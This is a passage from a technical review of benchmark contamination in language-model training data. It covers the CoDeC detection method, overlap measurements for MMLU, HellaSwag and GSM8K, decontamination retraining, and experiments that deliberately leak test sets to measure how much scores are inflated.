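But the gap looks more like memory of particular problems than familiarity with a type of text. If CoDeC measured that familiarity, removing the overlapping questions should have made less difference, because thousands of similar problems were still in the training data. Perhaps Qwen2.5 was trained on the GSM8K problems many times among varied other mathematics, and so learned them individually, while Pythia's short extra training used only MMLU and changed how the model handled all such questions. The study doesn't test this explanation.

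### Familiarity or membership

The results for the three groups of models don't show whether CoDeC can tell a training document from an unseen document of the same kind. In June 2026, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested this in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, using Pythia and the test set EleutherAI held out from the Pile. Held-out Common Crawl pages scored 84–86%, compared with 86–88% for pages in the training text. For the European Parliament proceedings, held-out documents scored 96–98% and training documents 92–97%. Near-copies shared between the two sets can't explain nearly identical scores across whole sources.

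CoDeC therefore can't show that a model trained on a particular set of texts. A score of 95% is just as likely if the model trained only on other texts from the same source. Zawalski and colleagues say in their paper that the score doesn't establish strict membership, and they write on the project's website that "CoDeC measures familiarity". They add that a model may recognise a benchmark's questions without having seen the answers.

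Results on GSM8K are even harder to interpret. OLMo 2's developers finetuned it on the GSM8K training problems but not the test problems. Zarzecki and colleagues found that the training problems scored 86% with the 1-billion-parameter model, 56% with the 7-billion one and 17% with the 13-billion one. The unseen test problems scored above 80% with the two smaller models and between 60% and 80% with the largest. For the two larger models, the training problems therefore looked less familiar than the unseen ones, the reverse of the result for Qwen2.5.

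Zarzecki and colleagues compared three detection methods on 25 models and found that 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Their tables add up to 71 correct verdicts out of 144 for CoDeC. This tally is harsh, since many of the trials required CoDeC to separate matching training and test sets, and ambiguous scores counted as errors. It is still a reason for caution about using the method to prove that a developer trained on a test. The researchers recommend it only as a rough indicator for comparing many models on one dataset.

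Another method, LLM Dataset Inference, did better on the Pile, with 28 of 32 verdicts correct. It combines many membership tests and compares the suspect texts with texts known to be unseen, which must be of exactly the same kind. When Zarzecki and colleagues used test questions from MMLU and the reading test DROP as the unseen texts, it wrongly classified the other questions in those benchmarks as training data for all three OLMo 2 models, probably because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty or style.

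### How much the 99.9% depends on the choice of datasets

The same problem affects CoDeC's main result. The seen datasets were mostly large general sources such as Wikipedia, code and web pages, while the unseen ones were mostly benchmarks and single documents. The two groups therefore differ in date, type and variety, as well as in whether the model trained on them. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proposes checking for this by training a classifier to distinguish seen texts from unseen ones without access to the model under test. If the classifier succeeds, a detection method may be responding to differences in content. All six of the paper's comparisons between texts from different corpora failed this check. Zawalski and colleagues don't report such a check, and their groups would very likely fail it too.

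The results for the older methods support this. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which membership tests did little better than chance once researchers made the seen and unseen texts comparable. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a survey of 50 papers, also found that such tests performed close to random guessing on pretraining data, and suggests that models may learn the overall distribution of their data rather than individual texts. In the CoDeC study, the same kind of test reached 76–90%. Some of the improvement comes from scoring whole datasets instead of single texts, but the seen and unseen datasets were probably also easier to tell apart.

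Some evidence suggests that CoDeC does more than sort datasets by type. The team included two narrow samples of the Pile, one of music articles from Wikipedia and one of software licences, and reports that training data score near 100% however varied they are. The finetuning experiments kept the dataset the same and changed only the training. For six models with undisclosed training data, the team also compared competition problems from different years. The median score was 5 to 15 percentage points higher for years before the training cutoff than for later ones. These differences are much smaller than the gap between seen and unseen datasets in the main test, and are probably a better guide to what CoDeC can detect in practice.

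### What the Nemotron models can show

The evidence is weakest for Nemotron-CC because the only unseen benchmark for Nemotron-H was the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 31%, and sampling error alone is about eight percentage points at that score. The rest of the unseen group consisted of the books, news, reviews, website and private files.

In the seen group, only seven of the ten "Nemotron-CC" samples are Common Crawl pages, drawn from different years and quality levels. The other three come from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv, which aren't separate parts of that corpus. NVIDIA trained its models on a wider mix of sources, so these three may well be training data, but they aren't evidence about Nemotron-CC. None of the ten is labelled as synthetic text, so the test leaves out the generated questions and answers, which are the part of Nemotron-CC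 most likely to resemble benchmarks.

The team's wider survey of models offers some indirect evidence. The table gives CoDeC scores for three models not finetuned for chat.

| Dataset | Pythia 12B | Nemotron-H 8B | Nemotron-H 56B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training problems | 5% | 75% | 50% |
| GSM8K, test problems | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| AIME 2025 | 3% | 31% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 30% | 49% | 30% |
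| GPQA (hardest subset) | 25% | 37% | 7% |
| HumanEval | 28% | 21% | 8% |
| HellaSwag, test items | 11% | 3% | 2% |

Nemotron-H 8B scores higher than Pythia on mathematics and exam questions and lower on HellaSwag, as would be expected if training on questions and answers had made exam questions more familiar. The larger Nemotron-H model mostly lacks this pattern, except on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores suggest that the training mix contained the benchmark's training problems or close copies of them, which may have come from a source other than Nemotron-CC.

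### Scores that mean something else

Larger models tend to score lower. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Nano scored above 55% on eight datasets in the survey, while the 253-billion-parameter Ultra never exceeded 22%. Zawalski and colleagues think that large models rely less on memorised patterns because they can work out more without them. But in the OLMo 2 results, the score for problems that all three models had trained on fell from 86% to 17% as model size increased, so a low score for a large model doesn't show that its developers kept a benchmark out of the training data.

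At the other extreme, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. It is so heavily trained for chat and reasoning that it handles plain text badly, repeatedly predicting the end of the passage and the start of a reply. Its confidence fell even when the context was an exact copy of the target text. Other models score 0% on a dataset made of one repeated text, so running a model on such a dataset is a useful check before trusting any of its scores.

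The scores also depend on the choice of context. When the team replaced the random context with the most similar sample in the dataset, MMLU fell from 37.2% to 0.5% and the Pile from 83.7% to 52.8%. The gap between them stayed wide, but the Pile, which the model had trained on, now scored in the range that normally indicates unseen data. The limits of 60% and 80% apply only to random context, and even then the team is inconsistent, because its website starts the ambiguous range at 40%.

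Formatting labels such as "Question:" that weren't in the training text can also lower a score, even for training data, because the context shows the model where to expect them. A recent use of CoDeC may have run into this problem. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) measured scores of 28.2% on GSM8K and 45.9% on MATH for Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.3% and 14.9% for Pythia 1.4B. They then made a version of GSM8K that kept the word problems but redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in each prompt, and all five of their models scored 0% on it.

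That doesn't show that the models no longer recognised the problems. If the scored text included the new definitions, one example would have made the layout of the next set easier to predict, raising the model's confidence however familiar the underlying problem was. The 45.9% also doesn't support Senatorov and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen3-4B could solve much of MATH by recall, because CoDeC doesn't measure whether a model's answers are correct. The comparison with Pythia does suggest that the newer model is more familiar with such problems.

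## How much overlap changes benchmark scores

Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of MMLU's questions almost word for word in DCLM-baseline. *K2-Horizon* treats such copies as a source of inflated scores and reports removing them before training. NVIDIA did not remove benchmark text from Nemotron-CC, partly because Li and colleagues had removed the matching text from DCLM-baseline and seen no drop in the MMLU score.

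Both findings can be true, because the effect on a score is the product of two numbers. Let *f* be the share of test items that a model met in training, and *g* the number of points by which this raises its accuracy on those items. The benchmark score then rises by

*f* × *g*.

If 27.7% of a benchmark's items overlap with the training corpus (*f* = 0.277), the benchmark score rises by 0.3 points if the overlap adds an average of 1 point on those items (*g* = 1), and by 8.3 points if it adds 30 (*g* = 30). Searching a corpus can estimate *f* but not *g*. To estimate the effect on scores, researchers have compared results on overlapping items with results on the rest of the benchmark, retrained models after removing the overlap from the training data, or deliberately added copies of benchmark items to the training data.

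### Comparing items within a benchmark

Comparing items takes the least compute of these methods because it works on finished models. In 2024, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* used this method to choose between ways of measuring overlap. The researchers calculated an "estimated performance gain", a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items without overlap. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items overlap, and a model answers 70% of those and 50% of the others correctly. Its overall score is 58%, so the estimated gain is 8 points.

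For each model and benchmark, the researchers looked for the amount of overlap at which this gain was easiest to distinguish from statistical noise. They estimated that the largest Llama 1 model (65 billion parameters) gained 25 points on Big Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models, which trained on the Pile, gained roughly 2 to 8 points. Up to about half of the COPA items overlapped with the training text, but this had no measurable effect on scores.

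These estimates are probably too high. Picking the cut-off that gives the clearest gain favours large estimates, and overlapping items may be easier anyway. For example, the method found a significant gain on HumanEval for all three Pythia models even though the Pile predates that test, probably because functions that resemble common code are easier to write.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the same approach and found a lot of overlap for SQuAD and MATH but no gain in scores. The SQuAD result is unsurprising because the test gives the model the passage anyway. For MMLU-Pro, so many items shared 8-grams with the training text that Meta couldn't reliably estimate the gain.

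### HellaSwag and WikiHow

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models built at the French research institute Inria. Early in training, the smallest model scored well below similar models on HellaSwag. The benchmark's items come from WikiHow articles and ActivityNet video captions, so the team scored the two groups separately.

They also searched the training data of OLMo 2 for the last sentence of each WikiHow prompt followed by its correct ending. They found 19% of these items, with a median of 12 copies each. The fourth column of the table gives the scores on those items.

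| Model | ActivityNet | WikiHow | WikiHow items found in OLMo 2's data | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 63.7 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 53.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 59.4 |
| CroissantLLM | 50.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| Gaperon-Young-1.5B | 48.8 | 53.8 | 55.9 | 51.8 |

The models rank in the same order on the video captions and the WikiHow items, but their scores differ much more on WikiHow. OLMo-2-1B leads the Gaperon model by 10.9 points on the video captions and 18.6 points on the WikiHow items.

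Exact copies explain little of that lead. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on the items found in its training data than on WikiHow items in general, while the other models in the table gained 0.5 to 2.1 points on the same items. The overall scores imply that about two thirds of HellaSwag comes from WikiHow, so the copied items make up about 13% of the benchmark. Even if copying caused the whole 4.3-point difference, it would add less than a point to OLMo-2-1B's HellaSwag score.

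A model can also benefit from WikiHow pages in its training data when a search finds no copies of the benchmark items. Xu and colleagues classed none of HellaSwag's items as dirty in DCLM-baseline, though they classed about a third as suspicious. HellaSwag adds labels such as "header" and "step" to its WikiHow text, so a 50-character substring that includes a label won't match the original article. The training text may therefore contain the article, including the correct ending, without being counted as a copy.

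Training on WikiHow may help a model even when the particular article is missing from the corpus. The model takes the test by choosing the ending to which it assigns the highest probability. The correct endings come from WikiHow, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model trained on thousands of WikiHow articles should assign higher probabilities to text in their style.

Godey and colleagues don't claim that overlap explains the whole difference in scores, since the stronger models may also be better at the kind of reasoning these items need. They recommend drawing training text and tests from different sources because the two effects are so hard to separate afterwards.

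### MMLU questions found in training data

Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two generations of OLMo for the exact text of each MMLU question. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's. One educational website in OLMo 2's data contained a large share of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations.

OLMo 2 trained mostly on DCLM-baseline, and the team suspected that the dataset's quality classifier favored benchmark items. To test this, they mixed 35 benchmark items into 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer options and the solution. DCLM-baseline's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high. The team's own classifier, designed to select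 accurate and well-written text of any kind, did not rank them high.

If a filter keeps the top tenth of pages and all the pages with test questions are in that tenth, those pages become ten times as common in the filtered data. The effect should be weaker when a question is only a small part of a long page. The two generations also differ in more than the classifier. The first OLMo trained on Dolma, whose punctuation rule probably removed many quiz pages or their answer options.

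The team then compared ten models on the questions found in OLMo 2's data and on the remaining questions. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the questions in its training data. But the other nine models also scored higher on them, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger gap than OLMo-2-7B, at 8.4 points.

If copying were the main cause, OLMo 2 should stand out, as it did slightly on HellaSwag. Either all ten models trained on many of the same questions, which is possible because they all learned from web pages, or the questions that appear online are easier. Godey and colleagues also note that their search flagged some uninformative wording, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and missed copies with different formatting.

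Even if copying accounts for OLMo 2's whole gap, the effect on its overall MMLU score is only about 1.5 points, with *f* = 0.24 and *g* = 6.2.

### Scoring without the overlapping items

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* deals with a looser kind of resemblance. Its researchers, at the South Korean company NAVER and the university KAIST, compared how often each word occurs in a corpus and in a benchmark. Their measure is the cross-entropy

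−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the word's share of the benchmark text and *P*(*w*) its share of the corpus. The value is lower when the words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. On the ten tests they used for this comparison, models that trained on corpora with lower values generally scored higher.

They then selected a fifth of DCLM's documents, chosen so that their combined vocabulary was as close as possible to that of seven tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and the science test SciQ. A 3.3-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3 on those tests after training on the selected documents and 63.0 after training on random ones. On four other tests, the difference was only 0.8 points.

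Copied test items could have caused this gain, so the researchers looked for items that shared a 13-gram with training text. In samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora, nine of twelve benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items. The highest rates were in FineWeb-Edu, at 11.3% for BoolQ, 4.9% for SciQ and 1.4% for MMLU. These matches were mostly passages rather than answers. A BoolQ passage doesn't contain the yes-or-no label, and the test prompt already includes the passage.

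Next, they scored the models again without the overlapping items. This removed 161 of 36,934 items for DCLM. In a matched pair of runs, the advantage of the selected documents rose from 3.11 to 3.16 points, but removing so few items could hardly have changed the result. The search found only eight items from ARC-Easy, although Xu and colleagues classed about a third of that test as dirty in DCLM-baseline. The two searches covered different amounts of text, but such a large discrepancy suggests that many copied questions were still in the test.

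The evidence that vocabulary affects scores even without copying is stronger. On SWAG, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, at most 0.01% of items matched text in the three main corpora, yet models did better when the corpus's vocabulary was closer to the benchmark's. When the researchers selected documents to match a different group of tests, the average on the original seven fell to 61.3, below the result for random documents. That score should have risen if the selection had just gathered text that helps with every benchmark.

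### Removing overlap and training again

Retraining on cleaned text avoids the problem that copied items may be easier, because the original and retrained models both take the whole test. Li and colleagues looked for pages in DCLM-baseline that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. For MMLU they searched only for the last sentence of each question, so that differences in formatting would hide fewer copies. This search also flagged many unrelated pages. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens of the cleaned text.

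*Lexical Imprint* removed every DCLM document that shared a 13-gram with any of its twelve benchmarks. It then selected documents again from the remainder and trained new 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens.

| Training text | Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| DCLM-baseline | HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| DCLM, random documents | Average of seven tests | 58.3 | 58.8 |
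| DCLM, documents with similar vocabulary | Average of seven tests | 62.4 | 62.2 |

These changes are too small to mean much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't properly study the variation between training runs, so the rise of 0.9 points on MMLU doesn't show that decontamination helps. In the other study, the advantage of the selected documents shrank from 4.1 to 3.4 points, but this could also be chance, because averages for the same training text varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points.

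Other teams found similarly small effects. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes a 13-gram filter that removed 0.14% to 0.19% of documents. With the filter, English scores fell slightly, while the score of a model trained on ordinary French web pages rose. Idahl and colleagues saw no consistent difference in scores when they removed flagged pages from their sample of Nemotron-CC.

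These experiments are good evidence that exact copies don't explain why one open corpus beats another at this scale. Li and colleagues also found roughly as much MMLU overlap in Dolma 1.7 and FineWeb-Edu as in DCLM-baseline, which makes it less likely that copies gave DCLM-baseline its lead.

These comparisons are weaker evidence that copies never matter. All of them found copies by matching text, so reworded and translated questions stayed in both versions of the corpus. Li and colleagues deleted questions and options but left the rest of the page, which may include an explanation of the answer. The seven tests in the *Lexical Imprint* comparison leave out BoolQ and MMLU, two of the three benchmarks with the most matches.

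Li and colleagues' training runs were also short, at 280 billion tokens, about 7% of the size of the full DCLM-baseline. If those tokens were a random sample, a question that appeared once in the full corpus had only a 7% chance of being in the training data. Training on the whole corpus, or making several passes through it, exposes a model to many more of the copies.

Li and colleagues found a much larger change in MMLU scores in another experiment, although they weren't trying to remove test questions. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens each, using different deduplication settings. When the program deleted repeated lines of 13 tokens or more, the model scored 44.3 on MMLU. When it also deleted repeated lines of 5 to 12 tokens, the score was 32.5. The average on their 22 core tasks barely changed, from 45.3 to 44.5.

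Many answer options are that short, which Li and colleagues mention as a possible reason. The two runs also divided the corpus differently for deduplication, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, MMLU scores seem to depend heavily on whether the corpus contains intact lists and multiple-choice questions of any kind. Deleting only the test's own questions leaves nearly all of this material in the corpus.

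### Adding copies of the MATH test

The most direct way to measure the effect of overlap is to add a known number of copies of a test set to the training data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. One copy, with full solutions, is about 1.4 million tokens. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest. For that model, one copy is 0.02% of the training text and 100 copies are 2%.

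With up to 10 copies, the models' scores stayed close to those of models trained on clean text. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached 100% at the highest copy counts. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The gains came from memorising the exact text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, their largest model solved at most 0.04%, however many copies it had trained on. Larger models may still benefit from training on reworded questions. These models were all small and could solve almost no MATH problems without copies, so they had no mathematical skill for practice to improve. When other researchers finetuned the much larger Olmo 3 on reworded murder mysteries, its scores rose even on mysteries it hadn't trained on.

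A single copy had no clear effect on the share of problems solved, but it did lower the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss to a curve:

*L* = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−*α*).

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *C*₀ and *α* are fitted constants. As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so *E* is the lowest loss that could be reached by training larger models for longer on the same kind of text. For the clean corpus, *E* was 3.594. Almost every model trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that, which no amount of extra training on clean text could achieve if the curve is right. With 316 copies, *E* fell to 0.035.

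Loss and score behave differently because solutions are long. The loss improves if the model becomes slightly better at predicting each token, but to reproduce a memorised solution, the model must get every token right. A model with a 99% chance of producing each token correctly completes a 200-token solution 13% of the time, while one with a 99.9% chance completes it 82% of the time.

The limit of 3.594 comes from extending a curve fitted to five small models, all trained on one kind of web text, so it doesn't apply to clean training in general. A larger model trained on plenty of other mathematics could well have a lower loss without any copies of the test in its training data.

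Further training on new web text weakened the effect of the copies. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed and trained on up to 16 times as much text in total. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for models with few copies, which learned more from the new text, but raised it for models with many, because the copies became a smaller part of the training data. Extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the smallest model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

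Finetuning on MATH's official training problems also had mixed effects. It reduced the loss for models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, made no difference at 10, and increased the loss above that. The team suspects the heavily contaminated models forgot some of the memorised solutions and didn't learn enough mathematics to make up for it. A drop in a test score after finetuning can therefore indicate earlier contamination.

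The temperature at which developers run a test also affects the score. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make its choices more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies of the test, but only by a factor of about 2 for models trained on 10 copies or fewer. Scores fell most on problems with long solutions, because each random choice can lead the model away from the text it has memorised.

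The experiment covered one benchmark and small models, with one training run for each setting. A multiple-choice test may need fewer copies, since the model only has to rank a short correct option above a few wrong ones. The team also found that a widely used testing program had been marking about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong, an error far larger than most contamination effects in the retraining experiments.

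### Leaking test sets late in training

Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated their models on a larger scale. They collected the training and test sets of over 40 benchmarks, shuffled the answer options where they could, and mixed this data into the last stage of training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that stage used 100 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens. They called the contaminated models Garlic. The comparison models, called Pepper, had trained on the benchmarks' training sets but not on their test sets.

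The table gives scores with five worked examples in the prompt, first for Pepper and then for Garlic.

| Model size | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.2 → 69.0 | 38.8 → 39.1 | 51.8 → 53.5 | not tested |
| 8 billion | 82.1 → 83.8 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 52.0 → 64.9 |
| 24 billion | 83.5 → 89.9 | 55.9 → 70.9 | 75.6 → 88.3 | 52.2 → 79.8 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and the largest gained between 6 and 28 points. The models also differ in design and length of training, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

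Even so, none of these models came close to a perfect score on tests whose answers they had trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen2 7B, an ordinary competitor, only once test data made up 16% of the mix. At the highest proportions of test data, the model trained on the test sets several hundred times. Godey and colleagues suggest that the other text in the mix kept it from memorising everything. When test data exceeded 75% of the mix, the model memorised the items, but its scores fell sharply if the test's formatting was even slightly different.

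Part of the gain came from learning how to take such tests. Without examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose 18.8 points, from 43.4 to 62.1. With five examples, it rose 12.8 points. The examples alone had raised the Pepper model's score by 8.7 points, presumably by showing it the question-and-answer format, so it had less left to learn from the leaked tests.

The models also improved on some benchmarks that weren't in the collection. The score on CareQA, a test of medical knowledge, rose from 39.4 to 56.3 when test data made up 16% of the mix. Many MMLU questions are about medicine, so the model may have learned useful facts as well as the format. Scores on three other benchmarks, which cover physical reasoning, story endings and logical inference between sentences, changed by less than two points.

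The models' writing got worse as the share of test data rose to 50%. Another language model rated their continuations of short stories from 1 to 5, and the ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how much of the training text was test data. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no clear rise in scores from 10 copies in 6.9 billion tokens. OLMo-2-1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so a dozen copies of a HellaSwag item make up a share of its training text more than 500 times smaller than a dozen copies of a MATH problem would in that experiment. If the share alone decided the effect, a dozen copies shouldn't have helped OLMo at all. The 4.3-point difference may come from easier items, or it may arise because recognising a likely ending takes less exposure than writing out a solution. Researchers don't yet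 know whether memorisation depends more on the number of copies or on their share of the text.

Copies near the end of training probably matter more, since less new text follows to weaken their effect. None of these experiments tested this by moving the same copies from early to late in training. The Garlic models saw copies late in training, but they also saw a very large number of them. Developers still have reason to check the later stages carefully. In the *K2-Horizon* search, the reasoning data for finetuning had the highest rate of matching documents, 0.026%.

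Larger models also gained more from copies in the Llama 1, MATH and Gaperon studies. The retraining experiments that found little or no effect used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the smallest, used by Idahl and colleagues, had 0.6 billion. These experiments therefore can't rule out a larger effect in the biggest models, which can memorise more. But stronger models may have less to gain, because they can already answer more of the questions.

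Finally, the effect of overlap depends on whether the copied text contains the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues added complete solutions, and the Garlic models trained on questions with their answers, but most of the BoolQ matches in FineWeb-Edu were passages supplied with the test questions. HellaSwag is in between, since WikiHow articles contain the correct endings but don't mark them as answers. A high overlap rate is therefore less worrying for BoolQ or SQuAD than for MMLU, whose questions often appear online with their answers.
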